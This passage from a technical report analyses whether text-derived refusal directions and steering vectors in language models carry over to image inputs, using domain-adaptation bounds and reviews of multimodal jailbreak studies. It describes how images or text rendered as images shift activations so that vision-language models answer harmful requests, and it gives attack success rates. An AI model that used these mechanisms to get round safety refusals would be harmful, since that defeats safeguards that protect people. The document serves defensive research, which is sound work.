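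Something close to this happens in contrastive models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to place an image near its caption in a shared space. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) measured the distance between the average image and the average caption in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, and found that 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance lay along a single stable direction. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) tested individual concept directions as classifiers of modality. Many predicted the modality well, but a substantial number did little better than chance. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) proved that if the gap between modalities is a constant vector at right angles to all other variation, a linear classifier trained on one modality with a regularised squared loss works on the other. Chat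 models that accept images are not trained this way, so researchers have to measure whether their modality shift is at right angles to the safety direction.

### The bound along one direction

A deployed text direction is fixed, and only the threshold is open to choice. The relevant class is therefore much smaller than all linear classifiers: it contains one classifier for each threshold $t$, which labels an input harmful if its score exceeds $t$. Two such classifiers disagree exactly on the inputs that score between their thresholds. Half the divergence becomes

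$$\tfrac12 d = \sup_{I}\big|\Pr_S[s(x)\in I]-\Pr_T[s(x)\in I]\big|$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals, including those that extend to infinity. Only the distributions of scores matter now. Restricting the bound in this way is an application made here, as are the calculations that follow. The nearest precedent is *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025), which uses the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence to compare a vision-language model's representations with and without the image, but does not restrict it to a safety direction.

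The smaller class also removes the two practical obstacles. First, computing the supremum doesn't require a domain classifier. Sorting the scores gives the cumulative distribution for each modality, and subtracting one from the other gives a difference curve. The supremum is the largest value of that curve minus the smallest, known as the Kuiper statistic. Second, the VC dimension is 1, so with 100,000 scores from each modality the finite-sample term is about 0.07, provided the direction was estimated on separate prompts.

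In Case A, the text scores are centred on +2 and −2 and the image scores on −1 and −5, all with variance 1, and the threshold is 0. The three terms are:

- **Source error.** The detector mislabels a share $\Phi(-2)$, or 0.023, of the prompts in each class.
- **Half-divergence.** The interval with the largest gap contains all scores above about 0.45. It holds 47.3% of the text scores and 3.7% of the image scores, a difference of 0.44.
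- **Joint error.** The best threshold for text is 0 and the best for images is −3. The best compromise is −1.5, where each modality has an error of 0.154, so $\lambda$ is 0.31.

The bound is 0.023 + 0.44 + 0.31 = 0.77. The true error on images is 0.42.

Almost all the slack comes from one step of the proof. The detector uses a threshold of 0, while a threshold of −1.5 achieves $\lambda$. The two thresholds classify 15.4% of prompts and 26.6% of images differently, a gap of 0.11. The bound replaces this gap with the largest gap for any interval, 0.44. Using the actual gap would lower the bound to 0.44, very close to the true value, but finding the best compromise threshold requires labelled images.

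The table gives the same calculation for smaller shifts and for Case B, where the image scores are centred on +0.5 and −0.5. The source error is 0.023 throughout, and the bounds come from unrounded terms.

| Image scores compared with text | Half-divergence | λ | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Lower by 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Lower by 2 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
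| Lower by 3 (Case A) | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Means closer together (Case B) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

If the developer removes the shift in Case A exactly, the case matches the first row. The divergence is then zero, $\lambda$ falls to twice the source error, and the bound drops from 0.77 to about 0.07. If the developer removes only two thirds of the shift, the bound is 0.29. Case B has no shift to remove, so its bound stays at 0.87.

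Case B also shows how a domain classifier can underestimate divergence. In this case, 79% of the image scores lie between −1.4 and 1.4, compared with 27% of the text scores. A classifier with one threshold can't isolate that range, so the highest half-divergence it can give is 0.26, half the correct value.

The divergence can also be large when the direction transfers perfectly. Suppose harmful and harmless images score just like harmful and harmless prompts, but only 1% of the images are harmful while half the prompts are. The half-divergence is then 0.47, larger than in Case A, and the bound is 0.53, although the detector's error is still 0.023. A high bound can therefore result from a change in how images affect activations or only from a change in the proportion of harmful requests. Developers can avoid this false alarm by comparing sets with similar proportions of harmful inputs, if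 they know the proportions.

### Can λ be ignored?

The developer can compute the first two terms without labelling any images, but $\lambda$ requires labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that estimating $\lambda$ takes enough labelled target data to make adaptation unnecessary. They left it out of their own experiment, reasoning that one good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products because words of praise mean the same thing in any review. That argument relies on the same features having the same meaning in both domains, which is in doubt for activations produced by text and by images.

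*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to a closely related problem. In a concept bottleneck model, a linear layer predicts human concepts such as "striped" from the activations of a frozen network, and a second classifier uses only those concepts to classify the image. Few datasets label the concepts, so developers often train the first layer on a different collection of images. As with a text direction, they estimate a vector on one distribution and use it on another, although here both consist of images.

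Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ is negligible because the change between collections is mainly a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of images changes but what counts as striped does not. One rule then gives the right label in both collections. They conclude that the divergence is decisive, and estimate it with a linear domain classifier. The estimate's correlation with the actual increase in error was above 0.9 across four sets of images, and above 0.85 in a second test with photographs of birds and a general collection of labelled images.

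A shared rule does not guarantee a small $\lambda$, however, because the joint error $\lambda$ is a minimum over the class $\mathcal{H}$, and the shared rule may not belong to that class. In Case A, a dangerous request is equally dangerous as a sentence and as a photograph, so a shared rule exists for the requests. But the detector uses only scores. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, a prompt that scores −1 has a 1.8% chance of being harmful, while an image with the same score has a 99.97% chance. Any threshold gives both the same label, which will usually be wrong for one of them, so $\lambda$ is 0.31.

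A richer class can make $\lambda$ small, and *Euclid's Gift* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models with geometry problems, drops the term on the grounds that a strong enough classifier will exist as models improve. But a richer class can also increase the divergence. Suppose the activations in Case A also have an entry that is 0 for text and 1 for images. A linear classifier can add three times this entry to the score, which cancels the shift and lowers $\lambda$ to 0.05. The same entry also lets a linear classifier separate the modalities perfectly, so half the divergence rises to 1 and the bound to 1.07. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, note that the divergence is zero for a class containing only constant answers and equals the full statistical distance between the distributions for a class containing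 every possible classifier.

One result from the concept-probe experiments looks like a large $\lambda$. Schmalwasser and colleagues used a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes in which each task image shows a single object. They trained one concept layer on images of several objects that all share the concept. The layer's vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with reference vectors from the task images, and it was 100% accurate on images like those it was trained on. Its accuracy on the task images was 70%, although a layer trained on the task images reached 100%. A shift in scores would produce this combination of nearly correct directions and wrong classifications. Measuring $\lambda$ itself would have required fitting one layer to both sets of images.

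The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because both include pairs in which source and target are the same set. The divergence and the increase in error are bound to be near zero for these pairs, and with two collections they make up two of the four pairs. In addition, the abstract patterns had the highest divergences, but accuracy fell less for the layer trained on them (from 98% to 77%) than for the layer trained on images of several objects.

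The correlations may also reflect how Schmalwasser and colleagues chose their examples. To imitate a developer who has no concept labels for the target, they took images with the concept from the source and images without it from the target. A classifier can then separate the two groups by recognising which collection an image came from, without learning the concept, and this gets easier as the collections differ more. Divergence and error could rise together for that reason alone. The equivalent for a safety direction would be to subtract the average activation for harmless images from the average for harmful text prompts, which would give the harmful–harmless contrast minus the whole modality shift.

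Matching the two distributions doesn't guarantee a small $\lambda$ either, as a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues shows. Source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −0.5. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right about every point, so $\lambda$ is 0. Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the divergence 0. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier is therefore wrong at each point in exactly one of the two domains, so $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.

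For a safety direction, the counterpart would be a model in which harmful images score lower than harmless ones. After recentring, the pooled image scores could match the text scores perfectly while the detector got nearly every decision wrong, and this error could not be detected from the scores without labels. Such a complete reversal is unlikely in a model that inherited its refusals from text, but that is a judgement about the model that the bound does not support.

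### A separate bound for steering

Steering has no correct labels to compare with, so the classification bound doesn't apply. What matters is how much the added vector changes the model's behaviour. Let $M(x)$ be the refusal margin, the model's preference in its first-token scores for words that open a refusal over words that open an answer, when the activation at the chosen layer is $x$. The effect of steering is

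$$g(x) = M(x+\alpha\hat r) - M(x)$$

Suppose $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two activations never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. Pair each text activation with an image activation. Within a pair, the effects differ by at most $L$ times the distance, so the average effects differ by at most $L$ times the average distance. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that smallest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$. Therefore

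$$\big|\mathbb{E}_S[g(x)]-\mathbb{E}_T[g(x)]\big| \le L\,W_1(S,T)$$

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) uses this property of the distance to bound classifier error. This report applies the same property to steering.

If images move every activation by the same vector, $W_1$ is the length of that vector. Suppose steering raises the margin by 5 on average for harmful prompts, the shift has length 20 and $L$ is 0.1. The average increase for harmful images is then between 3 and 7. With a shift of length 60, the range is −1 to 11, so the bound no longer shows that steering helps.

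The constant $L$ describes how unevenly the model responds to the vector. If the margin were a linear function of the activation, adding the vector would change the margin by the same amount everywhere, so $L$ would be 0 and the average effect would be the same on images and text, however far apart their activations were. A large modality shift can therefore undermine steering only to the extent that the rest of the network responds differently to the vector at image activations. The experiments with emotion vectors don't test this, because they compared two vectors on the same images. A test would apply one vector to matched text prompts and images and compare the changes in the margin.

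Both quantities on the right-hand side are hard to estimate. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. For bounded inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant can grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so a picture that lengthens the input from 100 tokens to 1,600 could quadruple it. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) explains that the constants of successive layers multiply in the worst case. Sixteen layers with a constant of 2 each would then have a combined constant of 65,536.

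Estimating $W_1$ from samples is no easier. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) gives a guarantee in which halving the error in $W_1$ takes about $2^d$ times as many samples, where $d$ is the number of entries in each activation. That is about a million times as many for 20 entries, and far more than anyone could collect for 4,096. The distance between the average activations is easy to measure, but it gives only a lower bound on $W_1$.

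*TRACE* (2026), a method for tracing how a change in inputs affects a model's errors, estimates the Lipschitz constant with a high quantile of the gradient norms on held-out examples, and $W_1$ with the Sinkhorn divergence, a faster approximation. The same substitutions would work for steering, using the gradient of $g$. The result would be a diagnostic with no guarantee, because the quantile excludes the largest gradient norms.

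$W_1$ also counts movement in every direction. A shift orthogonal to everything that influences refusal adds its full length to the bound. The same kind of shift makes the classification bound vacuous over all linear classifiers. The remedy for classification was to keep only the score. For steering, this would be valid only if the effect depended only on the score, and there is no reason to expect that of a deep network.

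The bound also treats $g$ as one function for both modalities. But the model's reply depends on activations at earlier positions too, and for a pictured request many of these belong to image tokens. Two requests can have the same activation at the last token and still respond differently to steering. Let $g_S(x)$ and $g_T(x)$ be the average effects on text and on images when the last activation is $x$. If $g_S$ is $L$-Lipschitz, the bound becomes

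$$\big|\mathbb{E}_S[g_S]-\mathbb{E}_T[g_T]\big| \le L\,W_1(S,T) + \mathbb{E}_T\big|g_S-g_T\big|$$

The new term has the same role as $\lambda$ in the classification bound. It is small if the model uses the activation the same way for text and images, and steering the model on images is the only way to check this.

Even if the effect transferred exactly, it would not guarantee refusals, because the bound covers only the change in the margin, not its starting point. If the margin rises by 5, harmful text prompts that start at an average of −3 end at +2, where the model tends to refuse, but harmful images that start at −8 end at −3, where it still tends to answer.

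## How adding an image changes the harmful–harmless contrast

The bounds measure how far image activations lie from text activations, but not which requests moved. In vision-language models, researchers have found signs that images move harmful and harmless requests together, as in Case A, and signs that images move the two by different amounts, which changes the contrast. A model may also fail to represent the harm in a picture, in which case no direction can detect it.

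### The algebra of two shifts

Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$ be the average activations for harmful and harmless text prompts, so that the text direction is $v = \mu_h - \mu_b$. Suppose these averages move by $\delta_h$ and $\delta_b$ when the requests arrive with images. A direction estimated from images would then be

$$v_{\text{image}} = (\mu_h+\delta_h)-(\mu_b+\delta_b) = v + (\delta_h-\delta_b)$$

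A shift common to both classes cancels out of the harmful–harmless contrast. In *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, Alvandi and Rezaei (2025) derive an error bound for classifiers built from class averages. To a first approximation, their bound also depends on the shifts only through the difference between the two classes' shifts.

Only the part of each shift along the unit vector $\hat r$ affects the scores. The gap between the mean scores changes by $(\delta_h-\delta_b)\cdot\hat r$, and their midpoint moves by $\tfrac12(\delta_h+\delta_b)\cdot\hat r$. The table shows the effects of four pairs of shifts on the earlier six-prompt example, where $v$ = (3, 4), the mean scores are 7 and 2, and the threshold is 4.5.

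| | $\delta_h$ | $\delta_b$ | Image direction | Mean scores on images | Cosine with text direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | (−1.8, −2.4) | (−1.8, −2.4) | (3, 4) | 4 and −1 | 1 |
| Contrast shrinks | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Contrast rotates | (−4, 3) | (0, 0) | (−1, 7) | 7 and 2 | 0.71 |
| Harm not registered | (−3, −4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 2 | undefined |

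The common shift is Case A again, and a threshold of 1.5 would correct it. When the contrast shrinks, the direction is still correct, but the classes overlap because the gap is only 1. The rotation in the third row leaves the gap along the text direction at 5, but it would reduce the gap if the image direction kept its original length, as in Case B. In the last row the averages coincide, and if the full distributions coincide as well, the activations contain no information about whether the input is harmful.

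A second classifier, trained on labelled images, helps to tell these cases apart. Training fits its direction and threshold to those images, so a common shift or a rotation shouldn't reduce its accuracy. If it is also inaccurate, the activations at that layer contain little linear information about harm.

The shifts also depend on what a researcher treats as the text version of a request. The researcher can keep the harmful words and add a picture, or replace the harmful words with a picture of the same thing. The model has to detect the harm in the picture only in the second case. This choice accounts for much of the disagreement between studies.

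### ShiftDC and the appearance of safety

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* introduces the correction method ShiftDC and examines two models from 2023, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. In its experiments, the harmful content is in the image. For each request with an image, the researchers made a text version by replacing the image with a caption. They then trained linear classifiers at each layer to label activations at the last token as safe or unsafe.

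| Training inputs | Test inputs | Accuracy in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | about 90% |
| Text | Images | about 60% |
| Images | Images | about 65% |

When tested on images, the text-trained classifiers labeled about 95% of the safe inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. The researchers conclude that adding an image moves activations towards the safe side, so the model overestimates how safe a request is.

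We can roughly estimate the two shifts from these percentages if we assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread throughout, and that the 90% accuracy on text applies to both classes. On text, the harmful mean is then 1.3 standard deviations above the threshold and the harmless mean is 1.3 below it. On images, the harmful mean is 0.5 below the threshold and the harmless mean is 1.6 below it. So harmful inputs moved about 1.8 standard deviations towards "safe", and harmless ones only 0.4. The gap between the means shrank from 2.6 to 1.1, so moving the threshold to the new midpoint would raise accuracy from about 62% to only about 71%.

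The image-trained classifiers are more direct evidence that a common shift can't be the full explanation. They could use any direction and any threshold, but still reached only 65%. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this, since classifiers trained on the same number of text examples reached 90%. In these two models, the harmful–harmless difference seems to have shrunk along every direction, or never to have formed.

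There is also evidence of a common component. The experimenters compared the average shift with the text direction, which they define as safe minus unsafe. The cosine was above 0.7 for harmful images that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. With the sign used here, harmful minus harmless, these become less than −0.7 and more than −0.2. Even a blank image moved harmful requests towards the safe side, which can't be due to anything the picture shows. The experimenters also report that the cosine rises with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. That correlation is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only four sets of inputs, two of which they defined by whether the attack succeeded.

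ShiftDC removes the part of the shift that lies along the text direction. Let $x_{\text{img}}$ be the activation for a request with its picture and $x_{\text{cap}}$ the activation for the same request with a caption instead. The corrected activation is

$$\hat x = x_{\text{img}} - \big[(x_{\text{img}}-x_{\text{cap}})\cdot\hat r\big]\,\hat r$$

Projecting both sides onto $\hat r$ gives $\hat x\cdot\hat r = x_{\text{cap}}\cdot\hat r$. The corrected activation therefore has the caption's score, while its components orthogonal to the text direction still come from the picture. Because the correction is computed separately for each input, it removes both common and class-specific shifts. It can even add a harm signal that was missing from the model's response to the picture, if the caption mentions the harm. ShiftDC's success therefore doesn't show which of these problems it solved.

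The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three rows come from the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, where the rate for text alone was 49.2%. ECSO is an earlier defence that converts pictures into captions.

| Type of image | No defence | ECSO | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 45.4% | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Words rendered as an image | 69.3% | 43.0% | 39.7% |
| Both combined | 70.5% | 48.8% | 43.6% |
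| FigStep (instructions rendered as an image) | 62.4% | 9.7% | 8.5% |

On the combined images, ShiftDC lowered the rate by 24 to 30 percentage points in all five models tested. In LLaVA, captions alone account for most of the gain, but ShiftDC has the advantage of keeping the picture in the model's input. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, LLaVA scored 30.4 with ShiftDC, 30.5 without any defence and 25.4 with ECSO. ShiftDC requires two extra passes through the model, one to write the caption and one to read its activations.

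Results on newer models are much less favourable. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which proposes a competing method, tests ShiftDC on eight sets of requests. On Qwen3-VL-8B, ShiftDC reduced unsafe answers on three sets and increased them on five. On Gemma-3-12B, it reduced them on six, mostly by a few points, but the model's score on MME, another test of visual ability, fell from 2,111 to 1,479. On the two sets with openly harmful wording, ShiftDC increased unsafe answers in all four models tested.

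This may be because the image's effect has changed sign. In Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, D'Incà and colleagues found that safe and unsafe images share a visual component that points towards refusal, not away from it. ShiftDC restores the caption's score whether the image raised or lowered it, so if the image raised the score, the correction makes refusal less likely.

### When the harmful words stay in the request

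Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object to the evidence behind ShiftDC. When researchers move the harm from the text to a picture, they also rewrite the text, so the new wording could cause any change in the model's behaviour. Fraud and breaches of privacy, unlike bombs, are also hard to show in a picture, so a model that misses the harm may be reacting to an ambiguous request.

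Wei and colleagues therefore kept the harmful wording and added an image. Even a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES, another set of harmful requests, by 28%. Yet linear classifiers could sort the activations almost perfectly into three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's activations, the main axis separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second separated refused requests from answered ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models detected the harm but failed to refuse.

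When the harm in a request is in its text, a classifier can identify the request from the wording. Its accuracy on these requests therefore shows that the harm in the text is still detectable after an image is added, but not that the model would have recognised the same harm in an image.

Wei and colleagues also measured how far an image moves activations along the line from refused to answered requests. Harmful requests moved towards the answered end, and those the model answered moved furthest, while harmless requests hardly moved. On HADES this is partly true by construction, because the line comes from the same dataset, but the pattern held on other datasets. A refusal direction estimated from text could then lose its contrast between harmful and harmless requests while the harm remained readable along a different direction. Zhao and colleagues found that text models similarly encode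 harmfulness and refusal separately.

The content of the picture also seems to matter. As Wei and colleagues reduced the noise covering harmful pictures, both the movement along the line and the attack success rate grew.

### An audit of 15 model–layer combinations

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) also kept the harmful wording. They studied three layers in each of five models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. For each harmful request, they subtracted the activation without an image from the activation with an ordinary, harmless image. They then averaged these differences to get one estimate of the modality shift per layer.

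They then subtracted this vector while the models processed images from jailbreak tests, scaling it to the size of the shift that an ordinary image caused for the same request. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of equal length. The results for layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 63 requests held out from the estimate, were:

| Condition | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No image | 100% |
| With image | 16% |
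| With image, average shift removed | 62% |
| With image, random vector removed | 16% |

The first figure is 100% because Yin and colleagues chose requests that the model refused as text, so adding an image could only lower it. The random control shows that the 46-point gain comes from the direction of the vector, not from the disturbance. Removing the average shift beat the random control by a statistically clear margin in 13 of the 15 combinations.

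The size of the gain is less certain. In two other runs on the same layer, removing the shift brought refusals to only 35% and 33%. Yin and colleagues attribute the 35% result to mixing the requests used for the estimate with the held-out ones, but any effect of that mixing should have helped the method. In the 33% run, which covered 40 requests, doubling the strength of the correction raised refusals to 73%.

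The results depend even more on how Yin and colleagues counted refusals. Their main results use a list of refusal phrases. When they had another language model judge the responses instead, the average gain across the 15 combinations fell from 41 points to 8. With an image and no correction, the judge classified 81–95% of cases as refusals, compared with 11–32% using the phrase list. The judge counted soft refusals and deflections that the list missed. If the judge's classifications are right, much of the apparent collapse is a change in how the models phrase refusals. The gain over the random control still appeared in 13 of the 15 combinations when the judge counted refusals.

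#### Is the shift common to both classes?

In every combination, adding an image shifted each request in broadly the same direction as the average shift. The average shifts for ordinary and jailbreak images were also similar, with a cosine of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and at least 0.75 everywhere else. So most of the shift comes from the presence of an image, whatever it shows.

However, this comparison varies the picture but uses only harmful requests, so it estimates $\delta_h$ twice and doesn't measure $\delta_b$, the shift for harmless requests. Two shifts with a high cosine can also differ in important ways. An image moved LLaVA's activations at this layer by about 20 units on average, and two shifts of that length with a cosine of 0.95 still differ by about 6 units.

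That remainder also affected refusals. Yin and colleagues took the difference between the average shifts for jailbreak and ordinary images and subtracted it from the activations instead. (They call this "ShiftDC-like", though ShiftDC itself projects each shift onto the text direction.) This raised refusals by 26 points on average, compared with 22 for the average shift in the same run. If the picture's content made no difference, the vector would be mostly noise and should work no better than the random control. The results varied widely. At the latest layer tested in Qwen2-VL-2B, refusals rose from 21% to 90%, while at the earliest layer tested in Pixtral-12B they fell from 26% to 17%.

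The audit supports a large common component for harmful requests and a smaller one that depends on the image. It can't establish that harmless requests share the common component to the same degree.

#### The cosine with the text direction

Yin and colleagues also compared the average image shift with a refusal direction estimated from text alone. The cosine was positive in all 15 combinations, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65. They describe both vectors as pointing from refusal towards compliance, and they subtract the text vector to increase refusals. With refusal as the positive end, as in this report, the mean cosine is −0.35. In these models, adding an image moves harmful requests away from refusal, as in the ShiftDC experiments.

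A cosine of that size means about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction. The rest leaves the scores unchanged but may still affect the model's behaviour, which helps explain why removing the full shift had a different effect from removing only the text direction. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting a vector of the same length along the text direction didn't change the refusal rate.

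Yin and colleagues put the chance of 15 positive cosines at about 1 in 33,000, but this treats the combinations of model and layer as independent, and the three layers from each model are not. If each model is counted once, the chance of all five being positive is 1 in 32. The agreement also does not mean that one correction would work for every model. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations with the same number of dimensions, so Yin and colleagues could swap their image shifts. The shifts were almost at right angles, and neither increased refusals in the other model.

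### How a common shift can turn into a collapse

The algebra applies to one layer at a time, and later layers can change the result. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a text-aligned refusal direction with a direction for the modality shift, which they call drift. They found that images and other non-text inputs reduce the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. Stronger drift was associated with weaker separation and higher attack success.

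Guo and colleagues then counteracted the drift with a correction of fixed strength, which restored the separation and made the models safer. Subtracting the same vector from every activation can't change how well the scores at that layer separate the classes, but it can change what later layers do with those activations.

Suppose a harmful request scores 7 and a harmless one scores 2, and a later unit outputs the score if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The outputs are 7 and 2, a gap of 5. If an image lowers both scores by 6, to 1 and −4, the scores still differ by 5, but the unit outputs 1 and 0, a gap of only 1. Adding 6 to the scores before they reach the unit restores the original outputs, but adding 6 to the unit's outputs gives 7 and 6, which still differ by only 1.

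The same image can therefore shift harmful and harmless inputs alike at one layer and reduce the contrast between them at a later one. Guo and colleagues' findings fit this pattern. After the correction, the models regained their ability to recognise and refuse harmful inputs as the activations passed through the remaining layers. Guo and colleagues call this effect self-rectification. Their defence, ReGap, uses the recovery as a signal of how harmful the input appears to the model, and adapts the correction to each input.

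The shrunken contrast has the most direct support here of the three problems, and the intervention suggests that drift causes it. This also complicates the ShiftDC evidence, because its image-trained classifiers failed in the middle layers, but the harm may have been easier to detect in earlier layers, before the network processed the shifted activations.

### When the model does not register the harm

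This kind of correction cannot recover a difference between harmful and harmless inputs if there was none to begin with. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested for such a difference by keeping the words constant, so that only the picture determined whether a request was harmful. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the item in a picture, and showed it either ordinary objects, such as chairs and clothing, or dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives.

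They measured separation at the last token with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\text{FDR} = (\mu_s-\mu_u)^{\top}(\Sigma_s+\Sigma_u)^{-1}(\mu_s-\mu_u)$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the average activations for safe and unsafe pictures, and $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_u$ are their covariances. Park and colleagues add a small constant to make the matrix easier to invert. The ratio measures separation along the Fisher discriminant, the best linear direction. If activations are normally distributed, a classifier using that direction has an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{\text{FDR}})$. A ratio near zero therefore means no linear direction separates safe from unsafe pictures well, whether it was learned from text or images.

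The ratio was low across the layers, and the model paid little attention to the dangerous objects. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests didn't increase the ratio. The instruction made the model's first words more like a refusal for chairs as well as explosives, without separating the two any better. Adding a short written description of the picture raised the ratio. Removing the picture but keeping the description lowered it again, so the picture contained useful information that the model had made little use of.

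This is the clearest evidence for the third problem, though it concerns a single question and an old model. Even with a low ratio at the last token, the image tokens may encode the danger without attention carrying it forward. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) describes a similar failure in Qwen2-VL, where signs of danger in the image tokens fade from layer to layer and don't reach the region of activation space that corresponds to unsafe text.

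Newer models still have this problem, but it doesn't account for every failure. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a pilot test in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the harm was in the text, but only 53.3% were safe when it was in the picture. The experimenters then read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model appeared to overlook the dangerous element. In the other 63%, it responded to that element but missed what it meant for safety, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving general advice on swapping its parts.

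In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text tokens, and harmful parts of images received 3.0% of the attention on image tokens. These figures are hard to compare directly because attention is spread over many more tokens in an image, and the image figure depends on how many of those tokens the harmful part covers.

A steering experiment suggests that the activations for harmful image requests still carry some information about the harm. The steering vector was the average activation for harmful text minus the average for harmful pictures that the model failed to refuse. Adding it at layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma 3 increased the tendency to refuse much more for harmful image requests than for ordinary questions about images. Since the vector was the same for both, the activations it was added to must have differed. Some of that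 difference may come from the choice of datasets rather than from harm.

They then trained the vector to keep its effect on harmful requests while disturbing harmless ones as little as possible. On SIUO, a benchmark where the text and image are each harmless alone but dangerous together, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the improvement didn't come only from more refusals. But the method needs harmful images for its estimate, and the results don't show that a direction from text alone would work as well.

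#### Differences between current models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with various combinations of words and images. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models. The neutral wording asks for the steps of the activity shown, and "rendered" means the harmful text appears as an image.

| Model | Harmful words, no image | Harmful words, harmful picture | Neutral words, harmful picture | Neutral words, rendered text |
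|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

When the text of a request was harmful, adding a harmful picture barely changed the refusal rate in most models. The large effect in LLaVA-1.5 is therefore a poor guide to current models, at least on standard requests like these. Refusal rates fell much more when the harm was only in the picture, by between 5 points in Gemma 4 and 69 in GLM-4.1V. All five models refused more often when they could read the harmful text in the image, which suggests that words in an image reach the same refusal mechanism as typed ones.

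Li and colleagues also found that about five directions were enough to capture the distinction between safe and unsafe text, while images needed at least 50. The gap appeared both in models adapted from text models and in models trained on several modalities from the start. If harm in images is spread over that many directions, a single vector will miss much of it even with the right threshold, and even if the vector is a difference of means computed from images.

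## Importance weighting and why it rarely bridges text and images

If images move activations into a region that few text prompts reach, a developer could estimate the direction mainly from the prompts whose activations are closest to it. Importance weighting does this by giving each prompt a weight that reflects how common its activation is among images. It needs images but no labels for them, which makes it attractive for safety work.

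### Covariate shift and the weighted difference of means

Importance weighting is meant for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the densities of activations on text and on images, and let $y$ be the label, harmful or harmless. Covariate shift means that

$$p_S(x)\ne p_T(x),\qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x)$$

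Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed multiplying each training example's contribution by the density ratio $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. An activation that is three times as common among images as among prompts gets a weight of 3. For any function $g$ with a finite average,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,g(x,y)]=\iint \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,g(x,y)\,p_S(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy\,dx=\mathbb{E}_T[g(x,y)]$$

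The source density cancels, so a weighted average over text equals a plain average over images. Shimodaira used this for fitting models by maximum likelihood, but it works for class averages too. Applying it to the harmful inputs and then to the harmless ones gives a weighted difference of means:

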